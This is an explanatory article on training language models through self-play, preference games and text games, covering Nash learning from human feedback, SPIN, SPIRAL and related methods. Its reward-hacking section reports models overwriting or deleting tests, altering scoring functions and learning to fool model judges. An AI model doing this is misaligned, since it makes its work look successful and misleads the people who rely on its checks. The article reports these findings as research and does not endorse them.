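# Training language models through self-play and debate

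## What self-play is and why language makes it harder

Self-play means training a machine-learning system against copies or earlier versions of itself. The system plays both sides of a game and adjusts itself according to who won. Backgammon and chess programs trained this way reached or passed the level of the best human players. Researchers now apply self-play to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which generate text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. Two copies of a language model can play cards against each other or argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, or one copy can write problems for the other to solve.

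Self-play is appealing largely because it keeps supplying new challenges. People write problems slowly, and a learner exhausts any fixed set of them, but an opponent copied from the learner improves as the learner does. Some researchers hope that self-play will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes a system better at improving itself further. How well self-play works depends on the structure of the game and, for language, even more on what decides the winner.

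### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A two-player game gives each player a list of strategies and attaches a payoff to every pair of choices. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single table describes both sides. Here is rock-paper-scissors, with the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
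| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Players may also mix, picking each option with some probability. Suppose the column player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this mix, rock earns 0 per round on average, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy with the highest payoff against a given opponent. The column player loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to anyone who spots the bias and plays paper. The standard name for this loss is exploitability, the gap between what a player could secure with perfect play and what its strategy earns against the most damaging reply (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*).

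In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, this means both players choose each option with probability one third, since every reply to that mix earns 0 on average.

In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. Let A be the payoff table, x the row player's mix and y the column player's, so that xᵀAy is the row player's average payoff. If the row player announces x first and the opponent then picks the y that is worst for the row player, the row player can secure max over x of min over y of xᵀAy. If the column player announces first, the row player gets min over y of max over x of xᵀAy. By the theorem, these two numbers are equal, and the common number is called the value of the game (0 in the table above). A player with an equilibrium strategy secures at least the value against every opponent, including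 opponents that never appeared in training, which is the main theoretical reason for wanting self-play to end at an equilibrium.

Research on language models often uses the two players' win probabilities as their payoffs, which add up to one. Subtracting one half from each payoff turns this constant-sum game into a zero-sum game with the same equilibria.

### Going round in circles, and averaging

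In the simplest form of self-play, the learner repeatedly finds the best response to its current version and adopts it as the new version. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new version always beats the previous one, so a researcher who looked only at those win rates would think the learner was improving, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

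In 1951 George Brown proposed a different rule, fictitious play, in which each player answers the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in any finite two-player zero-sum game these averages converge to an equilibrium. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors. Both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, then rock seven times, and so on in ever longer runs. The totals even out:

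| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Shares | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11%, 33%, 56% | 0.22 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 22%, 33%, 44% | 0.11 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 31%, 33%, 36% | 0.02 |

A tenfold improvement takes a hundred times more rounds. Convergence can be even slower. Wang constructs a game with ten strategies per player in which the same improvement takes at least about a thousand times more rounds.

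The naive cycle also plays each option a third of the time, but this matches the equilibrium only because every win is worth the same. If rock's win over scissors counted double, the equilibrium would be a quarter rock, a half paper and a quarter scissors. The frequencies in fictitious play would move towards that new equilibrium, while the naive cycle would still play each option a third of the time.

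In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove that every game in a broad class of symmetric zero-sum games can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every player has a rating, and the difference in ratings determines the result. In the cyclic part, wins against some opponents always come with losses to others. Plain self-play suits transitive games because a player that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The learner also learns more from an evenly matched opponent than from a far weaker one, which loses whatever the learner does. Plain self-play fails in cyclic games. When Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields, training against mixtures of earlier agents produced much stronger players than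 training against the latest one. Preferences between written answers can also be cyclic, which makes preference tuning harder.

### Backgammon and chess from the rules

TD-Gammon, which Tesauro (1995) describes in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, was a small neural network that estimated the likely result of a backgammon position. It played both sides, scoring every legal move and taking the best one for the side to move. After each move, the training rule shifted earlier estimates towards the newest one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network started with random weights, so early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the checkers reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to an earlier program of Tesauro's that had learned from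 expert play. It got no further with the rules alone, and later versions added hand-made features that encoded expert concepts. One of these versions lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

DeepMind's AlphaZero needed no such features. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and choose moves for the two sides. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its estimate gets closer to the final score of −1, 0 or +1. The program started from random play and used 5,000 specialised processors for generating games alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018)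 report in *AlphaZero* that it overtook the champion chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. In the final evaluation, the finished version played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing six. AlphaZero always trained against the latest version of itself, and its success suggests that chess and Go are close enough to transitive for cycles to do little harm.

### Training a language model on scores

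Reinforcement learning means adjusting a system so that it earns more reward. For a language model the system under training is called the policy: a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 per question in that work, and something scores each of them. Each output then gets an advantage:

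advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a sum and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Self-play systems that write their own problems therefore have to write ones that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

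Earlier methods trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. The group average replaces that network. To keep updates small, the algorithm removes the incentive to move an output's probability far in a single update, and it applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

One model can play every role. A language model's output depends on the text it is given, so a different system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) is enough to assign it a different role. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model this way to play both sides of simple two-player games. The winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes the winner's outputs more likely and the loser's less likely, with both updates applied to the same weights. Sharing weights saves memory, and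 any improvement in one role immediately gives the other a stronger opponent. However, it also trains the same weights toward opposite goals, which can make training unstable.

In a zero-sum game, the two sides' rewards always cancel, so a model's average score against itself stays at zero however strong it becomes. Measuring its progress therefore requires outside opponents or separate tests.

The same method works when the roles are not opponents in the ordinary sense. One prompt can make the model a proposer, which writes problems, and another can make it a solver, which attempts them.

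### Who decides the winner?

The rules of backgammon and chess determine the result of every game automatically and without error. There are no such rules for deciding whether an essay is accurate, an argument is sound or a piece of advice is harmless. A language model can play against itself for as long as the computing budget lasts, but someone or something has to score the results. That score can come from three sources.

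In some text games, the rules still determine the result. Two copies of a model can play tic-tac-toe or a small version of poker in text, and the outcome is as certain as in AlphaZero's games. The open question is whether a model that gets better at poker also gets better at other tasks, such as mathematics.

A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is right. Training on its decisions is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). When a model writes coding problems and then solves them, running code can check the answers. A proof checker can check the proofs of a model that invents theorems to prove, and a test suite can check the repairs of a model that plants bugs in software and fixes them. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most self-play with language models stays in code and mathematics because programs can check the answers there.

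Where no such program exists, a judge has to read the output and evaluate it. The judge can be a person or another model. Training with a model as the judge is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Judges set the reward when two answers are compared, when one copy of a model tries to provoke harmful replies from another, and when two copies debate. A judge can score nearly any output, but the score may be wrong. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) concedes that people might be poor judges and that self-play has no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play.

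### Reward hacking

Training optimizes a model's score, so it can reinforce ways of raising the score without doing the intended task better. This is called reward hacking. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists examples from programming: models overwrite the tests that check their code, delete the failing checks, alter the scoring function, or end the program before it can fail.

A verifier can be vulnerable to this even when nobody tampers with it. The same paper studies tasks that ask for a general logical rule to explain a set of labelled examples. If the verifier checks only that the rule covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones, a list of the positive examples also passes. The verifier correctly checks what its designers specified, but they left out the requirement that the rule be general.

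Self-play is harder when a judge decides the winner, because a policy can learn to fool the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) starts from known tricks for fooling language-model judges and shows which ones a policy learns when it trains against a particular judge. An opponent who points out the trick may help, if the judge can tell a fair objection from a false one.

Self-play adds another problem because the proposer is also trained to maximize a reward. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proposer rewarded when the solver fails can write impossible tasks, and one rewarded when the solver succeeds can write tasks that teach nothing. In SPADE, the proposer attaches a hint to each task, and its reward is the difference between the solver's score with the hint and without it. Impossible tasks earn no reward because the hint does not help, and trivial tasks earn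 none because the solver does not need it. But the same weights write the tasks, attempt them and write the code that scores the attempts, so training needs separate safeguards against reward hacking.

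## Preference tuning as a game between two answers

Preference tuning makes a language model more likely to write the kind of answer people choose when they compare two. The standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns these choices into a single score for each answer. Since 2023, several groups have replaced the score with a game in which two copies of the model answer the same prompt and the answer people would prefer wins.

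### One score per answer

RLHF has two stages. Annotators read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer y a score r(y) so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

P(y beats y′) = exp(r(y)) ÷ [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by 2.2 points has a 90% chance. In the second stage, reinforcement learning raises the language model's average score, minus a penalty for differing from a reference model, normally the model from before this stage. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut from 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula for the chance of winning.

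Bradley-Terry scores, like ratings in a transitive game, cannot represent a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses an example with three people to show that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. From best to worst, one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

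Cycles can also be lopsided. Suppose these are the chances that the answer in the row beats the answer in the column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| **B** | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| **C** | 80% | 40% | 50% |

No set of scores fits this table, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A reward model must still assign scores, and Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting ones reproduce each answer's average win rate over the training data. If all pairs appear equally often, the scores here are about −0.27 for A, 0 for B and 0.27 for C. C scores highest because it beats A so often. A policy that maximises the score always writes C, which loses to B 60% of the time.

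To find the Nash equilibrium, let a, b and c be the probabilities of writing each answer. Every answer must win half the time against the mixture, or a player could gain by switching to one that wins more. For A this means 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.2c = 0.5. Since a + b + c = 1, the equation reduces to b = 3c. The same step for B gives a = c. The equilibrium is therefore 20% A, 60% B and 20% C, and no policy beats it more than half the time.

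The equilibrium is also less sensitive to who the annotators are. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of annotators, nearly equal in size, have preferences that together form a cycle. A tiny change in the size of one group makes the score-maximising policy switch entirely from one answer to another, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change.

It is less clear how often real preferences are cyclic. On a dataset of summaries, Munos and colleagues compared a reward model with a model of the same size that takes both summaries as input and predicts which one people prefer. At its best, the pairwise model matched people's choices about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for the reward model. This small gain might come from comparing the summaries directly, even if the data contains no cycles.

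### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues use the pairwise model, which they call a preference model, to define a constant-sum game. The payoff to policy π against policy π′ is P(π beats π′), the average chance that an answer from π beats an answer from π′ to the same prompt.

A preference model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, which often come from the reference model μ. The full payoff therefore includes a penalty for drift:

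P(π beats π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. For any positive τ, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and a larger τ brings it closer to the reference model.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, here a way of updating probabilities by multiplication. Each round has two steps, where η is the step size and ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one":

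1. Mix the current policy with the reference model: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Raise the probability of answers that do well against the mixture: π_new(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m)).

In the lopsided cycle with η = 1, suppose the policy and the reference model both start at one third for each answer, so the mixture does too. Against this mixture, A wins 43% of the time, B 50% and C 57%, and the update moves their shares to 31%, 33% and 36%. C gains at first, but as it becomes more common, B wins more often and starts to gain.

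Without the mixing step, the policy can keep circling the equilibrium. Mixing damps this motion by constantly pulling the policy towards a fixed reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8 ÷ (τ²(T + 1)).

The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every possible answer. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so the experiments used an approximation that mixes the two models one word-piece at a time and takes ordinary gradient steps. Munos and colleagues trained T5X language models to summarise Reddit posts and had a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the results. They varied how much of the reference model went into the opponent:

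| Opponent during training | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| The current policy (plain self-play) | 49% |
| Mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the reference model | 60% |
| Mixture with a weight of 0.75 on the reference model | 28% |
| The reference model alone | 15% |

The policy trained only against the reference model beat that model 94% of the time but lost badly to nearly every other model. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the preference model. They also caution that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because the two methods learned from different models of human preference and they did little tuning.

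### Playing against one's own answers

In 2024, Swamy and colleagues simplified the game with a method called SPO. Both players have the same options and mirror-image payoffs, so one policy can play both sides. The reward for an answer is its win rate against the policy's other answers to the same prompt. Each round multiplies the answer's probability by exp(η × win rate), then rescales the probabilities. The average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium. They tested SPO on robotics and game tasks with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are hard to run stably on large language models.

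The rescaling is also a problem for text because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Two methods from 2024 avoid that sum. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a constant. In this method, SPPO, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one should equal η × (win rate − ½), and training minimises the squared error. An answer that wins half its comparisons keeps its probability, one that wins 70% becomes more likely by a factor of exp(0.2η), and one that wins 30% becomes less likely by the same factor.

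Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), train on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, which cancels the sum over all possible answers. In the simpler version they ran, the model writes several answers, a judge ranks them, and DPO trains the model on pairs with a clear winner. The new model then writes the next batch.

Both groups measured their models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo and corrects for length:

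| Method | Starting model | Source of preferences | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 38.8% |
| DNO | Orca-2.5 (7 billion parameters) | GPT-4 | 33% |

Wu and colleagues used 60,000 prompts without answers and report an increase of more than 11 points. The DNO model rose from 7% to 33%, but its training had more outside help. GPT-4 ranked the candidate answers and wrote some of them, so part of the gain came from imitating a stronger model.

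Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact DNO update produces a policy that is preferred to the one before it. This alone doesn't guarantee overall improvement, since the learner that went from rock to paper to scissors also beat its predecessor every time.

### SPIN: learning to recognise the dataset's answers

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, do without a preference model altogether. Their method, SPIN, needs only a dataset of prompts with good answers, and counts the dataset's answer as the winner every time:

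1. The current version of the model writes its own answer y′ to each prompt.
2. A new version, which starts as a copy, trains to tell the dataset's answer y from y′. Its score for an answer is the logarithm of the new version's probability divided by the old version's. Training widens the gap between the score of y and the score of y′.
3. The new version replaces the old one and writes the answers for the next round.

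The score is built from the model's own probabilities, so learning to recognise the dataset's answers also makes the model more likely to write them. For one choice of loss, Chen and colleagues work out the ideal update:

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · [p_data(y) ÷ p_old(y)]^(1/λ)

Here p_data is the distribution of answers in the dataset and λ controls the step size. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the first appears 60% of the time in the dataset but only 20% of the time in the model's output. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 38% after one round and 49% after two. With λ = 1, it reaches 60% after one round. When the two distributions match, the fraction in brackets equals one and the model stops changing.

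Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed dataset limits how good the model can get. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the dataset's answers, has the same optimum, so SPIN can only help a model get closer to it. The target answers, which the paper describes as human, came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its creators generated with OpenAI's models, so the limit in these experiments was the quality of those models' answers.

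SPIN improved a version of Mistral-7B that had already trained on UltraChat. Four rounds with 50,000 of the same prompts raised the model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further supervised fine-tuning added less than one point. After two rounds, the SPIN model had also overtaken a version trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32 in the second, and were close to zero by the last.

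In one of the paper's examples, the starting model invented exact percentages when asked how people in Southampton commute. The dataset's answer was a general description of the options, with a disclaimer about not having current data. After one round, the model had learned to answer the same way.

### Why SPIN can be unstable

Later experiments found that SPIN's gains do not always last. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN for five rounds, starting from Mistral-7B, which averaged 48.42 on ten benchmarks. The averages after each round were 48.51, 47.82, 49.33, 48.61 and 48.57. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fluctuated between 33% and 40%.

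Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the gap is zero whatever the new version's weights are, so the objective does nothing to keep the model from drifting. This is an extreme case, since long answers are rarely identical, but the experiments show a related problem. During SPIN training the scores of both kinds of answer fell, which means the model became less likely to write the dataset answers it was supposed to imitate. The gap widened only because the scores of the model's own answers fell faster.

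Their alternative, SPACE, trains the model to classify each answer separately as coming from the dataset or from the previous version of the model. Training is meant to raise the scores of the dataset's answers and lower those of the model's own answers, and it did both in the experiments. The average on the ten benchmarks rose in every round and reached 52.43, with GSM8K up from 37.7% to 46.0%. SPACE has the same optimum as SPIN, so it makes improvement steadier but does not raise the best result training can reach.

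Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, trace the instability to the size of the scores. They show that SPIN is a case of adversarial imitation learning, a technique used in robotics. One player learns a reward that is high for an expert's behaviour and low for the learner's, and the learner changes its behaviour to earn more of it. In SPIN the language model plays both parts, and the dataset serves as the expert. SPPO and repeated DPO fit the same framework if the preferred answers take the expert's place. On this account, the opponent supplies new examples for the policy to move away from, while the dataset or the preference model still determines what it moves towards.

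SPIN puts no limit on the learned reward, so training can keep widening the gap between the rewards for the dataset's answers and the model's own. Li and colleagues' variant, SPIF, sets a fixed positive target for the reward on the dataset's answers and a negative target of the same size for the model's, and penalises the squared distance from each. In their tests, the size of SPIN's updates fell from around 10,000 to around 0.0001 during training, while SPIF's stayed between about 10 and 100.

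They compared the methods on 50,000 UltraChat examples. Averaging their four benchmarks after three rounds of self-play gives:

| | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPIN does no better here than supervised fine-tuning on the same data. SPIF does better, but its lead over supervised fine-tuning shrinks from 1.8 points on the smaller Qwen model to 0.7 on the larger one, probably because the quality of the dataset's answers limits how much a model can gain from them. Li and colleagues note that some of these answers are no better than the model's own, or even worse, and there will be more of them when the model is stronger. SPIN counts the dataset's answer as the winner even in these cases.

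### What the guarantees cover

Many of the convergence proofs apply to a policy that nobody uses in practice. For SPO and DNO, the proofs show that the average of all the versions produced during training approaches the equilibrium. Deploying that average would require storing every version and picking one at random for each prompt, which Rosset and colleagues call unrealistic. They instead deploy the version that scores best on held-out data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem also covers the average, while their experiments test the last version. In a cyclic game, the last version can be far from equilibrium even when the average is close.

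Averaging the weights of successive versions would need only one model, but it does not average their behaviour. The policies Munos and colleagues produced this way lost to their best Nash-MD policy 55% to 60% of the time.

Nash-MD's guarantee applies to the last version of the policy, but only in the game with the drift penalty. A larger penalty weight τ speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium closer to the reference model. A small τ makes the guarantee very loose. The summarisation experiments used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 training steps. With those values, the guarantee's formula gives a KL divergence limit of 12.5, so the policy could still be very different from the equilibrium. The formula also assumes exact updates, which the experiments did not make.

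Even if training converged exactly, the result would only be as good as the preferences that define the game. SPPO relied on PairRM, a small model that may misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on. *RSPO* (2025) points out that after several rounds of SPPO, the model can drift far from its reference model, where such errors are likely, and adds a penalty to limit this drift. *S-SPPO* (2026) identifies another problem, which is that a preference model can assign a large margin between two answers that mean nearly the same thing. It rescales the margins according to how similar the answers are.

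*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) separates the errors of the preference model from those of training. Its method does not change the language model's weights. It samples N answers to a prompt, compares every pair and computes an equilibrium among them. The bound on the remaining gap to the true equilibrium grows with the preference model's error, and solving the sampled game more precisely does not remove the gap. Even a perfect preference model would not make the answers true, because if most people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the equilibrium policy will give the confident one.

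## Playing board, card and word games to improve reasoning

Training on text games with fixed rules requires no preference model or judge. Researchers hope that practice at these games will improve a model's mathematics and general reasoning. Skill at the games themselves is of little use, since ordinary programs already play tic-tac-toe and small versions of poker perfectly. Test scores have risen, in some cases by ten points or more, but self-play accounts for only part of the gain, and the models may not have learned much strategy.

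### Adversarial Taboo

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on a conversation game between an attacker and a defender. Only the attacker knows the target word. The attacker must get the defender to say it unknowingly, and must not say it first. The defender tries to work out the word and can end the game by announcing a guess, winning if it is right and losing if it is wrong. If neither player has won after five turns, the game is a tie. A program can settle every game by searching the transcript for the word.

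The open models of the time did not reliably follow these rules, so the method, SPAG, first trained them to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Each model then played against a copy of itself and trained on the winner's side of the conversation. Cheng and colleagues added Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, to the training data to preserve the model's other abilities.

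LLaMA-2-7B started with an average of 49.2 on eight benchmarks, reached 50.2 after imitating GPT-4, and finished at 52.6 after three rounds of self-play. A control model trained only on Alpaca data after the imitation stage reached 51.2. Self-play therefore accounts for about 1.4 of the 3.4 points gained.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to competition, because two non-adversarial guessing games left the model below its starting score. In one of them, Twenty Questions, the drop came from the imitation stage, which lowered the average to 46.4. Self-play then raised it to 47.8.

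### SPIRAL: one model in both seats

SPIRAL skips the imitation stage and has one model play both sides of three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a three-card deck, and they bet in a single round. In Simple Negotiation, players trade resources that each values differently, and the player whose holdings gain more value wins. The model writes out its reasoning before every move, and each side's result becomes the reward for everything the model wrote while playing that side.

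The two seats are rarely equal. Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe wins 60% of games, draws 10% and loses 30%. The first player's average reward is +0.3 and the second player's is −0.3, so a baseline shared by both seats would be zero and would correct nothing. A separate baseline for each seat gives these advantages:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seat, shared baseline of 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.3 |
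| Second seat, shared baseline of 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |
| First seat, own baseline of +0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0 |
| Second seat, own baseline of −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |

With the shared baseline, training tends to reinforce whatever the model wrote when it moved first and to discourage whatever it wrote when it moved second. These effects would cancel over an unlimited number of games, because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to one, but in a batch of 128 samples they leave noise that overwhelms the useful signal.

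Liu and colleagues call their solution role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE). It keeps a running average b of the rewards R for each game and seat:

b ← 0.95·b + 0.05·R

advantage = R − b

If the first player's baseline is 0.30 and it loses a game, the baseline drops to 0.235.

When Liu and colleagues trained without these baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, often just a move such as "bet", and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, responses stayed between 1,300 and 1,500 characters. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noisy updates, but noise alone does not explain why the responses became so short.

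Sharing a baseline can even remove the learning signal. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* for a zero-sum set-up that scores the same output once in each role and puts both rewards in one group. An output that earns +0.4 in one role earns −0.4 in the other, so the group average is zero, the two advantages are equal and opposite, and the updates cancel. SPIRAL avoids complete cancellation because its two players write different text.

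### What carried over from SPIRAL's games

Liu and colleagues trained each model for 400 steps and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, one graduate-level science benchmark and one general knowledge benchmark. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself.

| Starting model | Before | Fine-tuned on the larger model's games | SPIRAL |
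|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The large gains are all on base models, which are trained to predict text but have little or no training in following instructions. The last two models, which already had such training, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 from Kuhn poker alone, so most of its improvement did not require a variety of games.

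Some of that improvement probably came from learning to give a usable answer. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of tic-tac-toe against Gemini 2.0 Flash than a player choosing moves at random (17.5% compared with 24.5%). At Pig Dice, which was not in its training set, the model won 0.2% of games before SPIRAL training and 99.8% afterwards. An instruction-tuned model with no SPIRAL training won 97.6%.

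Liu and colleagues also looked for specific habits that carried over from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, but calculated expected value in 78% of games and only 28% of solutions. These counts don't show whether the games taught the habits or encouraged ones the model already had.

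The opponent also mattered. Training against random moves made the model collapse, and training against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite produced early gains that levelled off. The model trained against Gemini won no games at step 16, so it had almost no successes to learn from at that point, but it won 62.5% at step 384. Self-play kept the games evenly matched, with the model's win rate against its version from 16 steps earlier staying between 50% and 53%.

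### MARSHAL: adding a cooperative game

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the negotiation game with a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints and share a point for every card they play correctly. Since players earn these points during the game, MARSHAL credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn onwards, so a hint given after three correctly played cards gets no credit for those cards. It then subtracts the average for that player's role.

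Yuan and colleagues also found that removing the separate baselines hurt the models trained on tic-tac-toe and poker, but had only a mild effect on the one trained on Hanabi, where both players receive similar rewards.

The starting model was Qwen3-4B, which had already trained on reasoning tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested it alone and in two systems that combine several copies of a model. In MAD, the copies debate an answer, and in AutoGen they work on it together. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

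| | Alone | MAD | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| MARSHAL, all three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

On its own, the MARSHAL model does slightly worse than SPIRAL, but it does better than SPIRAL when copies work together. This fits the idea that models learn to respond to others by playing games. However, the most striking individual results come from tests with few questions. The ten-point gain on AIME, a mathematics competition, is three more correct answers out of 30.

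MARSHAL gives clearer evidence than SPIRAL against training with fixed opponents. A model trained against an expert tic-tac-toe program was better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model but worse at Connect Four. A model trained the same way on Kuhn poker scored zero on all five other games.

### GameSmith: writing games and checking them

Small games eventually stop challenging the model. In later experiments with SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from 7–13% of games early in training to 25–31% at the end. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5 write new two-player zero-sum games to increase the supply. GPT-5 is not rewarded for writing them, whereas in systems such as Absolute Zero, the model being trained writes its own problems and is rewarded for them.

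Each game starts from one of three templates, based on SPIRAL's three games. The template contains fixed code that shows players the state of the game, hides private information and assigns the rewards. GPT-5 first writes the rules in words and then codes only the parts that differ, such as which moves are legal and who has won. In one of the new card games, the hand whose sum leaves the larger remainder when divided by a fixed number wins. In one of the board games, both players place the same mark and whoever completes a line loses.

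A program can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. GameSmith therefore replays games from the same random seed and compares the results:

- Renaming the marks or coordinates must leave the outcome unchanged.
- A changed rule must have an effect, normally a different outcome in at least one game.
- Replacing the opponent's hidden cards must not change what the other player sees before the reveal.

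Further tests check that every game ends, that the players' rewards sum to zero, and that at least a quarter of games between two simple programs playing to win have a winner.

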